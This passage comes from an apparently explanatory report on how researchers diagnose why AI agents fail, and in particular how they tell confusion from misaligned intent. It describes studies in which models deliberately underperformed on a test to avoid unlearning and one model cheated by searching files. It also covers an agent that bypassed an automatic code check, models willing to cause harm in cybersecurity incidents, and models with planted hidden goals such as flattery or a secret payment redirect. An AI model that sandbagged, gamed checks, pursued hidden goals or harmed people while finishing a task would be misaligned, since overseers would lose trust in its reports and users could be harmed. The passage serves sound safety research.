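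In one run, nine of the models rewrote an email at step 43, and seven of these rewrites led to success in all five continuations. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and all five of its continuations failed, whereas only two of five failed when the agent repeated its original refund. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that accepts any guess within a fixed distance of the labelled step. With a tolerance of one step, the two diagnoses would count as equally good under such a score.

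A successful repair doesn't show why the agent went wrong. In 17 of the failures, the agent never opened an image that it needed, and a replacement action that opened the image often fixed the run. Two of the diagnosing models did well on these tasks even though they couldn't read images, because they didn't need to know what the image showed or why the agent had skipped it. To find out whether the agent skipped it through haste, forgetfulness or ignorance, an investigator would have to locate the step by replay and then try the interventions from that step.

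### Telling confusion from intent

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* classifies a harmful action as misalignment if the model knew it violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. Several experiments from 2026 were designed to distinguish the two by changing the situation.

In an experiment by Aditya and Gerson, models took a mathematics test and found a document saying that if they scored above 50%, they would undergo unlearning instead of being deployed. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. R1's reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, although its behavior looks like self-preservation. The researchers then edited the materials to make clear that the user had not asked for a low score, without telling the models to do well. Deliberate failure fell to 4.2% for R1 and to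 zero for o3.

A more obvious clarification, that the goal was to measure the model's maximum ability, worked less well, and R1 still failed deliberately in 34.9% of runs. In many of these, it acknowledged the sentence but reasoned that it had to avoid scoring too high. Aditya and Gerson take this to mean that the clarification didn't change how R1 understood the situation, but a model that wanted to be deployed might reason the same way. The more successful edits also made the threat less prominent, for example by moving it into a list of past changes, so they may have weakened a motive as well as removing confusion. In the discussion under *Why did my model do that*, one of the researchers remained confident about R1 but called the evidence for o3 "far from conclusive".

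An edit can also introduce a new influence. When asked to guess a secret number, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by looking through the computer's files. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5% when Aditya and Gerson presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, but the model also became more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The serious framing may therefore have had a larger effect than the 20-point drop. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends tests whose instructions have a single clear meaning, which at least removes one such complication.

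Varying a suspected cause by degrees gives stronger evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a file to a programming project, but an automatic check blocked the addition until many existing errors were fixed. Kimi got around the check in 13% of runs. This rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, as expected if the model was avoiding the work. When asked about the situation in the third person, Kimi never recommended leaving the errors, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task.

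The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would catch it. Kimi didn't choose the narrow review more often when it had a workaround to hide. They conclude that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. Kimi may still have known that the user would disapprove, but suspected a test or failed to see that the narrow review would hide the workaround. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper that includes a study of Kimi's shortcuts, relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody knows a model's true motive.

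Confusion and intent can also occur together. Anthropic investigated several cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models and found two recurring problems: the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a task. A model that is only confused should sometimes make the opposite mistake, taking a simulation for the real internet and stopping unnecessarily. If its misreadings nearly always allow it to continue, its goal is probably influencing how it reads the evidence.

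### Models with a known fault

When a failure arises naturally, nobody can check whether the diagnosis was right. Researchers can instead test a diagnostic method on models in which they have planted a fault, as Taylor and colleagues did with sandbagging. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this purpose. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or holding a secret political loyalty, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly.

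These models represent goals and habits from training, so the other causes need separate test cases. The company could prepare several copies of its migration agent. In one, the software would replace one command in 200 with a random alternative. In another, it would mask the sentence about customer records so that it gets no attention weight. A third would start with a history full of deletions, a fourth would have extra training that rewards finishing, and a fifth would lack the database's manual. An unaltered copy would be the control. Investigators who didn't know which copy was which would then run the interventions and name the cause.

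*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes a harder test, with two models that take the same bad action for different reasons. In a trial version, a user owes a friend $500. One model has a hidden assignment to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The other honestly pays the friend, and the researchers then change that letter everywhere in its history. Both models' records then show a payment to the wrong address, and a good method should implicate only the model with the hidden assignment.

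A planted fault may behave differently from one that arises in ordinary training. For example, models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour contradict themselves more than ordinary models do, which could make them easier or harder to diagnose. Success with planted faults is therefore only moderate evidence that a method works on natural ones. Failure is more informative, because if a method misses a planted wrong goal, researchers can't rely on it to rule out a wrong goal in an agent whose goal is unknown.

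The results also help the company decide how far to trust a diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a method detects 80% of planted wrong goals and falsely reports a wrong goal in 10% of the copies without one. If wrong goals cause 5% of real failures, only about 30% of the method's reports of a wrong goal will be correct. When a second method with the same error rates also reports a wrong goal, the chance that the diagnosis is correct rises to about 77%, provided the two methods make mistakes independently. Two tests that rely on reminders probably wouldn't make independent mistakes, because both would tell the agent that someone cares about the rule.
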